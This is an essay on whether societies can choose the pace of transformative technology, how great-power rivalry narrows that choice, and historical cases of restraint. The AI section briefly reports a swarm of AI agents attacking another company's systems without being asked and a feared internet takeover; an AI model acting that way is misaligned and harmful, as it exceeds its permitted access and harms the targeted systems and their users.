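# Governing the Pace of Transformative Technology, and What Great-Power War Does to It

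## What the question is and the terms it uses

Politics partly determines how fast a powerful technology arrives and who controls it. Governments fund some inventions and forbid others, companies decide what to release and when, and states that fear each other tend to hurry. Scholars who study the long-run future ask how much choice societies have over these outcomes, whether that choice matters for later generations, and how rivalry and war between the strongest states affect it.

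Suppose that a machine able to do most of a research scientist's work arrives over three years, in two states that expect to fight each other. Each keeps its best systems secret. An engineer who wants six more months of testing has to persuade a general who believes that the other side will not wait. Diplomacy will probably come too late. Governments spent about three years negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, 25 years after the first bomb. Now suppose that the same machine arrives over fifteen years, between states at peace. Early versions fail while they are still too weak to do much harm, inspectors gain experience, and the two governments can exchange accident reports. But during the extra twelve years, people die of diseases that the machine would have helped to cure, and nobody can promise that the peace will last.

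The contrast changes speed and hostility together, but in the real world either can change without the other. A technology that arrives slowly among enemies may be worse than one that arrives quickly among friends, because the enemies have fifteen years to build weapons around each new version. Evidence that delay helps in peacetime therefore doesn't show, without further argument, that it helps in a cold war.

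### The terms

A transformative technology is one that changes economic, military or political life on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Steam power is the obvious example. Nuclear weapons also qualify because they changed war between the strongest states on that scale, even though they did little to change most of economic life.

A great power is a state with worldwide interests and the military strength to defend them against any rival. Founders Pledge, in its *Great power conflict report* for philanthropic donors, uses nearly the same definition and expects the United States, China and potentially India and Russia to meet it this century. In *Risks from Great Power Conflicts*, a talk to an effective altruism conference, Tse (2018) instead listed the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which include Britain and France but not India. A war between China and India could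 therefore count as a great-power war only under the Founders Pledge list.

Great-power war means direct, sustained fighting between the armed forces of two or more great powers. The two world wars are clear examples. The Cold War, a rivalry that included proxy wars, does not count, and neither does a border clash that stops after a week.

Pace is how fast a technology's capabilities grow and spread. Growth and spread can happen at very different rates. Between 1945 and 1954, the largest American bomb became about a thousand times more powerful, but only two other states built a nuclear weapon. Manner covers who develops a technology, the order in which its parts arrive, and the safeguards in place. A secret military project produced the fission bomb in 1945, and the first reactor to supply an electricity grid followed in 1954. If civilian utilities had developed fission first, under inspection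 from the start, the manner would have been quite different even though the physics was the same.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. One example is a nuclear war whose smoke blocks sunlight long enough to starve everyone. Founders Pledge also counts a complete halt in growth and progress, which is more debatable, since some people might not consider a contented world without growth or progress a catastrophe. War is a risk factor, a condition that raises the probability of several different catastrophes. Tse compares it to tobacco, which kills through lung cancer and other diseases.

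Lock-in means that one set of rulers, institutions or values becomes very hard to change for a very long time. The usual worry is a dictatorship whose police and censors are machines that never tire or defect. One milder historical case is the Confucian doctrine that Han emperors made official in the second century BC, which shaped Chinese government, with interruptions, into the twentieth century. Founders Pledge lists totalitarian lock-in as one of five routes from great-power tension to global catastrophe. Cooperation does not reliably prevent lock-in. Tse warned that a system of global governance might help to control dangerous technologies but could also raise the risk of a permanent worldwide tyranny.

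### The argument in four claims

1. Societies can choose the pace and manner of a transformative technology, to some degree.
2. That choice affects how the long-run future goes.
3. Rivalry between great powers narrows the choice.
4. War between great powers can remove the choice, or make its results worse.

If the first claim is false, the others are moot, since rivalry cannot narrow a choice that nobody has. The claim is empirical, and "to some degree" leaves it broad. One can accept that a government can delay a technology by five years and still doubt that it can prevent it. The most serious challenge is military-economic adaptationism, the political scientist Allan Dafoe's thesis that competition pushes societies towards whatever technologies make them stronger. On the other side, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, rejected the idea that AI development carries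 fixed odds of disaster in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He holds that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can inspect it, and whether they will hold it back (or the law makes them) when something looks wrong. This argument is mainly about how AI is developed. It shows that developers have decisions to make, but leaves open the harder question of whether a developer who makes the careful decision can stay in business.

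The second claim mixes fact and value. Whether early decisions about a technology persist for centuries is a factual question, though one with few good tests, because nobody can observe how the twentieth century would have gone if nuclear weapons had been developed more slowly. People who agree on the answer can still disagree about how much it should count against the harms of delay, partly because they give different weight to future people. Suppose, for illustration, that a ten-year delay causes 50 million deaths because cures come late, and lowers the probability of human extinction by half a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that reduction saves 40 million lives in expectation, so someone who counts only the living should narrowly reject the delay. Someone who also counts the 80 billion people who will live in later centuries if humanity survives, each as a tenth of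 a living person, should value the reduction at 80 million lives and favor the delay.

The third claim is again empirical, and it does not depend on war breaking out. Founders Pledge notes that two of its five routes, technological disaster and the failure to cooperate on shared problems, could lead to catastrophe without a war. In a separate study, *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*, Founders Pledge argues that strategic competition has sped up transformative technologies in the past and even caused some of them, and that racing makes governments paranoid about their rivals' intentions and inclined to build secretive bureaucracies. But it concedes wide uncertainty about the size of the effects on catastrophic risk and, for some of them, about the direction. The direction can be unclear because, for example, a state that fears a rival's hackers also spends more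 on its own security.

The fourth claim is that war could remove the choice outright, if governments at war stop treating delay as an option. Tse said that wars typically speed up technological development, often with public money, and that countries become more willing to take risks to develop a technology first. His example was India's nuclear programme, which he traced to its 1962 war with China. The example is only suggestive, because China tested its own bomb in 1964 and India did not test one until 1974, so the war was at most one cause among several.

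Judging what would "make its results worse" again depends on values, including how much future people count and who ought to get the technology. Many people who deplore the speed of the wartime American bomb project would have deplored a German bomb far more. Amodei's own case for continuing to build AI includes the premise that authoritarian states must not build it first. Someone who gives that premise great weight will accept more haste than someone who thinks an uncontrolled system is equally bad in anybody's hands.

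### Where the idea comes from

In June 1945 a committee of scientists in the American bomb project, chaired by the physicist James Franck, warned the government that a surprise nuclear attack on Japan would set off an arms race, and urged a demonstration and international control instead. The government went ahead with the attack, and that December some of their colleagues in Chicago founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to continue the argument publicly. They were thinking mostly about the next few decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a much longer period. His 2002 paper *Existential Risks* gave the term its modern meaning and recommended speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argued that, if one counts all the people who might ever live, even a small cut in existential risk is worth a very long delay in technological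 development. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) added war to this framework as a risk factor. William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) put more emphasis on values, and compared the present to molten glass that people can still shape before it sets. The four claims combine the scientists' concern about rivalry with the philosophers' concern for the much longer term.

### AI at the end of 2026

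AI has made the question urgent. In November 2026 the groups that maintain Lean, a programming language for computer-checkable proofs, certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. An Anthropic mathematician found the proof with the help of the company's model, Claude, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In the same month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself, though human researchers remain in control of the work. Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions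 because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

The acceleration is the main reason the laboratories now discuss pace. Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems in a repeating loop, could shorten the time between generations until it is too short for safety work. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this loop was starting across the industry. His second reason was an incident in July in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, without being asked to. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

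Amodei proposes pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work and institutions can keep up. In 2023 he saw little sense in a slowdown, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks today's models are strong enough to learn from, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

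Other people in the industry had already made the third of the four claims. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. OpenAI, which had paused training of its most capable models in September, complained on 30 November that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories kept to comparable standards. It proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and loosening those limits as safety methods improve.

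These companies have products to sell, and a common speed limit could protect whichever of them leads when it takes effect, which is a reason for some suspicion. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for the signatures from employees of rival firms, or for a pause that OpenAI says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Agreement is also far from general, since both Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown.

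People who want to slow down disagree most sharply over how much time is available. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) replied that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so a deal with China is probably necessary. Lifland reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown might be enough, although he grants that Amodei never quite says so. The United States could perhaps take one year out of its own lead, but if the work needs ten, most of that time has to come from an agreement with a rival.

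## Whether competition leaves societies a choice over technology

A plan to slow AI down assumes that someone can do so. The standing objection is that no one can, because if one state holds back, another will go ahead, and the technology will arrive anyway, perhaps a little later and in worse hands. Allan Dafoe's 2015 paper *On Technological Determinism* gives the most careful version of this objection.

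### Selection by competition

Dafoe complained that scholars mostly use "technological determinism" as a label for theories they want to dismiss. He used it for a family of claims that stress either autonomy, meaning that technology develops along lines that nobody in particular chose, or social shaping, meaning that technology changes how people live and govern themselves. Both come in weaker and stronger versions, and one can hold either without the other. For example, someone could consistently think that printing took off in Europe through the accidents of Gutenberg's career and then split the Church, or that somebody was bound to invent the zip fastener but that it changed very little. Only autonomy threatens the idea that societies can choose the pace of a technology, and social shaping, if anything, makes that choice more important.

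Dafoe also thought that determinists and their critics can both be right, because they often work at different scales. There is much more room for decisions over five years in one country than over a century across the whole world. A historian studying a Victorian railway company finds engineers disputing the width of the track and Parliament settling the dispute in 1846, while a historian comparing the great powers of 1820 with those of 1920 finds that all of them built railways.

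Military-economic adaptationism is his explanation of why societies have less choice at the larger scale. Societies differ, for many reasons, in their machines and in the skills, laws and organizations that go with them. Some of these combinations yield more wealth or military strength. Societies that have them grow faster, win more wars and attract imitators, while the others lose ground or copy them. Over time the powerful combinations survive, whether or not anybody intended that. This can happen without conquest. The American warships that entered Edo Bay in 1853 did not conquer Japan, but Japan opened its first railway in 1872, introduced conscription in 1873 and destroyed a Russian fleet in 1905. Its leaders chose how to modernize, but they had little choice about whether to do so if they wanted to stay independent.

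A technology can spread through competition without making anyone better off. Early farmers were often shorter and sicker than foragers, but an acre of crops feeds more people than an acre of forest, and over several thousand years farmers displaced or absorbed most foragers.

Recent history weakens the case for adaptationism. Tanisha Fazal found in *State Death* (2007) that the violent elimination of states almost stopped after 1945. If so, the harshest form of selection has hardly operated for eighty years, leaving market competition and the fear of falling behind. That fear may be enough to drive adoption, but it depends on what leaders believe about their rivals, and leaders can be wrong or change their minds. Dafoe treats adaptationism as a special case of a broader theory, sociotechnical selectionism, that leaves room for other pressures. Where voters or regulators decide which technologies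 survive, the survivors will differ from those that competition would select.

### Whether somebody else would have invented it

Adaptationism explains how a technology spreads once somebody has it. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, which says that unless research and development effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He reasons that instruments and general understanding keep improving, so even a neglected route becomes easy enough for a tiny effort to succeed. He names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that unlimited effort never reaches it. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do it, although research continues in other fields, as would happen under an effective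 and permanent worldwide ban.

The conjecture doesn't specify when any capability will be obtained, so someone could accept it and still campaign for a fifty-year delay. Bostrom also allows that funding can bring some capabilities forward, that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, and that people may obtain a capability and never use it.

Simultaneous invention is the main evidence about what determines the dates of inventions. If independent inventors keep reaching the same result at the same time, stopping any one of them delays the result very little. Ogburn and Thomas's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922) listed 148 such cases and concluded that inventions are inevitable once their preconditions are in place. The sociologist Robert Merton later collected 261 and argued that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. The law professor Mark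 Lemley agrees, and in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* he attributes many of the true exceptions to an accident or error in an experiment.

The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that nobody who compiled these lists surveyed all the discoveries that had a single author, so the lists show only that duplicate discovery is possible. (Roughly) Daily (2025) reports his tentative estimates that 2–3% of scientific discoveries are simultaneous and that an invention has perhaps an 8% chance of reinvention within a decade. If that 8% held constant, the typical lost invention would stay lost for more than eighty years, which is surely too long for anything important. People seldom reinvent what they can already read about, so the estimate probably understates the chance of reinvention had the first inventor failed. Important inventions also attract more people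 than ordinary patents do. Still, 8% is far below what Merton's picture suggests.

The argument from simultaneous invention depends heavily on how close in time two inventions must be to count as simultaneous. Lemley used the light bulb as an example of near-simultaneous invention, and IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011) replied that none of the examples it examined was near-simultaneous. Kevin Kelly's essay *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a history that lists 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison. Their work stretched over about four decades, so both sides have a point. With that many inventors, it is very hard to believe that electric light would never have been invented, but the list is weak evidence against a ten-year delay.

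*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) claims that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever people now choose. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They point to Charles Hall and Paul Héroult, who discovered the same way of smelting aluminum in 1886 on opposite sides of the Atlantic, and to the Aztecs and the Spanish, who developed irrigation, bureaucracies and standing armies in isolation from each other. They also estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available only around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it.

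Barnett and colleagues are most persuasive on the cases where societies seem to have restrained a technology. Countries could give up nuclear power with little disadvantage because coal and gas can replace it. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery failed because smugglers carried the designs abroad, and American restrictions on encryption software collapsed in the 1990s. The restraint on human cloning looks real, but Barnett and colleagues answer that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about one generation.

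In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, who founded a rival kind of AI company, calls the thesis unfalsifiable because whenever people forgo a technology, the thesis's defenders can say that its advantage was not decisive. The complaint is fair, since Barnett and colleagues never say in advance how large or how quick an advantage must be. Drago's historical cases are more mixed. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys and built paved roads, yet they never used carts. But none of their neighbors had carts either, so going without them brought no competitive disadvantage, and the case fits what adaptationism predicts. The essay *No True Scotland* concludes from premodern cases like this one that the workable branches of the technological tree are limited, but more numerous than one would naively assume.

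A bigger problem for the thesis is that Barnett and colleagues themselves concede that delay and regulation may be possible, and that only giving up a powerful technology entirely seems beyond humanity. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools to slow down, not to give up the technology permanently. So one can agree with Mechanize about where the technology will end up and still side with the employees about how fast to get there.

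### The case for choice

Other scholars study how particular technologies were designed and find choices at every stage. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker founded this approach, called the social construction of technology, with a 1984 study of the bicycle. Athletic young men valued the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s because it was fast and daring. Many women and older riders thought it was dangerous because it threw people over the handlebars. Manufacturers tried many designs. Riders first wanted air-filled tires for comfort, and the low "safety" bicycle became standard only after those tires also proved to win races. Technical merit alone could not determine which design became standard, because the groups disagreed about what a bicycle was for.

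Constructivists worry about how belief in technological inevitability affects politics. *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026), a paper on computing research, argues that people who accept inevitability stop asking whether they want a technology and only try to soften or delay its harm. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) extends the point to weapons, citing the historian Alex Roland's view that military technology is not inevitable either and that people can resist the forces behind it. The bicycle, a common constructivist example, is poor evidence about weapons because choosing the wrong design did not put a country at risk of invasion.

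The political theorist Langdon Winner was interested in whom a design serves. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), he described a Chicago reaper factory that installed molding machines in the 1880s for about half a million dollars. The machines made worse castings at higher cost, and the owner scrapped them after three years, but by then they had broken the skilled workers' union. Winner thought people have by far the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, before investment and habit fix it in place.

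In 1989 the economist Brian Arthur modeled how increasing returns can lock in one technology. Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. In an example with invented numbers, half the buyers prefer A by 9 points and half prefer B by 9 points. Each purchase makes a technology worth 2 points more to the next buyer, because there are more mechanics and spare parts. At first people follow their own taste, and the lead wanders like a running count of coin tosses. Once A is five buyers ahead, its lead is worth 10 points, so every later buyer chooses A, even those who prefer B. Lock-in is certain and takes 25 purchases on average, but each technology has an even chance of winning. A government that wants B can lock it in at the outset by buying five units. If A has locked in and sold another hundred units, the government would have to offer a buyer who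 prefers B a subsidy worth more than 201 points to choose it.

The technology that wins can be the one that serves everyone worse in the long run. Arthur suggested that nuclear power might be an example. The US Navy chose light-water reactors for its submarines, which gave them a head start in power stations, though some engineers thought gas-cooled reactors would have been better. Other economists, notably Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, replied that clear cases of lock-in to an inferior technology are rare, because somebody can usually profit by organizing the switch. Competition between states also works against lock-in. If one technology gives an army a large advantage, a country locked into another will discover this through competition with its rivals. Accident is therefore most likely to decide the outcome where the alternatives are about equally powerful, or where everyone has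 made the same mistake.

Clancy's *Are Technologies Inevitable?* also finds roles for both accident and necessity. Inventors combine existing components, and early leads matter because the number of possible combinations is enormous and exploration is haphazard. But the useful combinations may be few, and human inventors can look ahead in a way that biological evolution cannot. Clancy therefore concludes that policy can have a large effect on timing, sequence and details, but that major technological paradigms will probably turn up eventually.

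Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson wrote the best-known recent case for choice, *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that workers don't automatically benefit from new machines. Workers gain when machines give them new and more valuable tasks, and when they have enough bargaining power to claim part of the proceeds. In the early decades of British industrialization, output grew much faster than wages, and many people worked longer hours in worse conditions. Pay and conditions improved later, partly because workers won political rights and could organize. Acemoglu and Johnson want AI developers to build tools that make workers more useful instead of replacing them. Barnett and colleagues reply that any tool that needs a human operator will lose to one that doesn't. Neither side has a decisive test. But the British history is about who gained from industrialization, and no great power of the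 period kept its position by refusing to industrialize. The history is therefore much stronger evidence that societies can choose how to adopt a technology than that they can choose whether to adopt it.

### How long a state can hold out

A hypothetical example shows why delaying a technology is so different from never adopting it. Two states start with equal power. One adopts the technology and its power grows 4% a year, while the other abstains and grows 2%, so the abstainer falls further behind every year. After *t* years the adopter is stronger by a factor of (1.04/1.02)^*t*, which is about 1.1 after 5 years and 2.6 after 50. If the abstainer adopts in year 5 and then also grows 4%, the ratio stays at 1.1, a disadvantage most states could survive.

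How long a society can wait depends on the largest ratio, *R*, that it can safely tolerate. The limit is ln *R* / ln(1.04/1.02) years, or about 21 years if *R* is 1.5. If the technology instead makes the adopter grow 30% a year, as some people expect of advanced AI, the limit falls to 20 months, and after five years the adopter is 3.4 times as strong. Whether a society can survive a short delay therefore depends on growth rates as much as on the length of the delay. The tolerable ratio also varies. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous.

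Selection of this kind works only under certain conditions, most obviously the presence of rivals. In the past, a country that stopped growing eventually faced others strong enough to invade it or force it to reform, as Bostrom notes in a shorter chapter also called *The Future of Humanity*. A single world authority would have no outside competitor, so it could hold a technology back indefinitely. It could also hold back reform indefinitely, which is a serious drawback of controlling the pace of invention this way. Distance from rivals gives a society a milder form of the same freedom, but few societies are that isolated now.

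The technology must also give its adopter a real advantage, and soon enough to matter. Otherwise a state can abstain without losing much, as a country with cheap gas can do without nuclear power. An AI system that its builders cannot control gives them no lasting advantage, so two well-informed rivals might both prefer to wait. But states act on the advantage they expect. Competition corrects a mistaken expectation only after somebody has acted on it, and if the technology is dangerous enough, that may be too late for everyone.

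The final condition is that the rivals cannot enforce an agreement to abstain. If both states in the example abstain, the ratio stays at 1 and neither needs the technology for defense. Such an agreement requires each side to catch cheating before it becomes decisive. If inspectors take five years to find a secret program, the cheater gains about 10% on its rival at 4% growth, but becomes more than three times as strong at 30%. Kulveit, replying to Mechanize, argues that determinists ignore the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together, and that a civilization able to act on shared intentions could steer its technology. The argument is logically sound, but nobody has shown that coordination will improve faster than AI does. States have sometimes held back even while rivals remained, so the conditions put pressure on states to adopt a technology but do not force them to.

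### What remains to be chosen, and when

Whether a technology is developed is a separate question from when, in what order, and by whom. Nuclear fission illustrates the difference. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin in December 1938, and laboratories in several countries confirmed the result within weeks. It is hard to imagine physicists missing it for the rest of the century. But a bomb by 1945 required a government willing to spend about two billion dollars, and that government put the bomb ahead of the power station. Germany, where Hahn and Strassmann worked, did not get a reactor running before the war ended. The case for determinism is strongest on whether fission would be discovered, and much weaker on when it would be put to use, for what purpose first, and by whom. That leaves room for differential technological development, Bostrom's advice to develop protective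 technologies first, even if the dangerous ones arrive eventually.

A society that has room to choose may still choose badly. David Collingridge described the difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a society could easily change a technology but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as safe refrigerants around 1930. When Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, much of the world's refrigeration already relied on them.

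Both halves of the dilemma have exceptions. Governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons in 1987, helped by the prospect of substitutes. The Franck committee foresaw a nuclear arms race before anyone had tested a bomb. Amodei changed his mind about a slowdown because he thinks models are now strong enough to learn from, which is almost a restatement of the dilemma. If he is right, the useful period for control lies between the first systems we can learn from and the first we can't manage, and faster progress shortens it.

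Collingridge advised keeping alternatives available and preferring technologies whose failures people can find quickly and fix cheaply. Alternatives cost money to maintain even in peacetime. Under rivalry, maintaining them also risks falling behind, because the other side may be spending the same money on going faster.

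## When societies have delayed or given up a technology

States, companies and scientists have many times held back technologies that promised an advantage over rivals, so competition is not the only thing that determines whether a technology is pursued. Some of them cheated, however, and others gave up very little.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand them over to an international authority. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how the offer came about and why it failed. The physicist Niels Bohr had urged Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and open talks on controlling it. After Hiroshima the idea reached the State Department, where a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal asked consultants led by Robert Oppenheimer to design a scheme.

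The consultants thought inspection alone would not be enough, so they proposed a UN Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. States would keep their power stations and buy fuel from the authority. It would spread its plants over several countries, so that no country would be left with all of them if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs last.

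President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan, and soon regretted it. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts in a Carnegie Endowment essay. He had added swift punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto, and made a survey of Soviet resources the first step. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, saw that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States gave up anything, and the United States could then have walked away.

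Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Every country would destroy its bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, the veto would stay, and each country would punish its own violators. In December the commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, but the plan failed because the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Both sides had continued their bomb programs during the talks, so the plan did not delay either one. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and the number of bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

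Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed the sites that American bombers needed to hit, and some Americans were openly arguing for a preventive war. American generals wanted the bomb because their shrunken army could not defend Europe, and they expected to keep their lead. One war plan assumed that the American monopoly would last until 1956. Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. Negotiators could not have brought about the changes that might have rescued the plan, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or rough equality in weapons.

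One episode cannot prove that failure was inevitable, and historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one. Still, a government with a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in history officially proposed to give it up, which hardly anyone would have predicted in 1940. A skeptic can fairly reply that the United States risked little, because Baruch's stages let it back out before it had lost anything. Los Alamos National Laboratory credits the plan with a legacy in nuclear safeguards, the inspections and accounting rules that now apply to civilian reactors in most countries.

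### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists worried that an escaped bacterium might spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer published an easy way to move genes between organisms, which meant many laboratories could do similar experiments. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and on inserting DNA from tumor viruses.

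As far as anyone knows, biologists complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at the Asilomar conference center in California, with lawyers and journalists present, and agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards matched to the risk. Riskier experiments required sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab, and a few experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into rules for the researchers it funded. It began to relax the rules about two years later because nobody had come to harm.

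The scientists paused a few lines of research for about seven months, then worked more slowly for several years. The research was valuable, since Genentech, which Boyer co-founded in 1976, had bacteria producing human insulin by 1978. But the pause was easy to keep. The people who asked for it led the field, a few public agencies paid for most of the research, and a biologist who broke the pause could not have published the result. Everyone also knew that a meeting would soon reconsider it. Many participants hoped that regulating themselves would keep politicians from regulating them, and the organizers left biological weapons off the agenda.

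It is doubtful that the pause prevented any harm. James Watson, who signed the letter, later called the episode a mistake. Asilomar is good evidence that a small profession can stop briefly when its leaders ask, but we can infer little from it about cases where people have much to lose by stopping or the military is interested.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program without asking for anything in return. His advisers thought that germs were too slow and unpredictable to be much use in battle, and that nuclear weapons already deterred attack. They also worried that poorer states would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans developing and stockpiling such weapons, but it was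 set up without inspectors.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons program. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian drug organization, which came to employ tens of thousands of people and worked on weapons made from plague, anthrax and smallpox. Some of this work used the gene-splicing methods that biologists, including Soviet ones, had discussed at Asilomar. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect.

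Cheating was easy because vaccine and weapons factories use much the same equipment, and foreigners had no right to inspect either. Suspicion also helped keep the program going. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

The United States has kept to its renunciation of germ weapons for more than fifty years, and there is little sign that the Soviet program ever gave Moscow an advantage. This counts against the view that a state must match every weapon its rival builds. A defender of adaptationism can answer that germ weapons were never worth much to a nuclear power, so abstaining did not put the United States at a disadvantage. But competition did not stop the Soviet Union from breaking the agreement either, and one bad leak of weaponized smallpox could have killed people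 all over the world.

### The Montreal Protocol

The treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals is the most successful of these cases. After Molina and Rowland's warning in 1974, the United States banned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in most spray cans in 1978. The chemical industry, led by DuPont, resisted further limits, arguing that the science was unsettled. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone above their Antarctic station was thinning drastically every spring. Two years later, in Montreal, 24 countries and the European Economic Community agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. By 1992 governments had moved up the deadline for a complete phase-out in rich countries to 1996.

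In 1986 DuPont dropped its opposition to international limits on CFCs and began supporting them. It could make substitutes, but nobody would buy them at a higher price unless a rule took CFCs off the market. American officials calculated that the benefits of preventing skin cancers would be many times the cost of the limits, even if the United States acted alone. The Montreal Protocol barred members from trading CFCs with countries that stayed out, and after 1990 a fund paid poorer members' costs of complying.

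Violations of the Montreal Protocol are hard to hide because the banned chemicals escape into air that anyone can sample. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, which they could detect without inspecting factories. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. Every member of the United Nations now belongs to the treaty. Its scientific panel estimated in 2022 that ozone over most of the world would return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

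The world gave up very little when companies replaced the chemicals in refrigerators and air conditioners, because people kept the appliances. A similar bargain over nuclear weapons would have required a harmless substitute that deterred invasion just as well.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Berg and his colleagues acted a year after gene-splicing became easy. Some biologists are now trying to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria, which nobody will be able to make for at least a decade. Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognize germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect it, and the viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria might not recognize it either.

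In December 2024 a group of scientists published a warning about mirror organisms in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. Several of them had considered creating such organisms a long-term goal until their own analysis persuaded them of the danger, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The danger is still theoretical. A mirror bacterium would find less food it could digest, and British government advisers have pointed out that its reversed structure might also make it worse at infecting cells, according to the Russian-language kz24.news report *Опасность зеркальной жизни*.

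Collingridge's advice to prefer technologies whose failures people can find and fix does not help with mirror life, because the first failure might be irreversible. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarizes a recommendation by RAND, an American research institute, to prevent the first mirror organism by working openly with rival scientific powers, especially China. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* also calls for international guardrails well before anyone can build such an organism.

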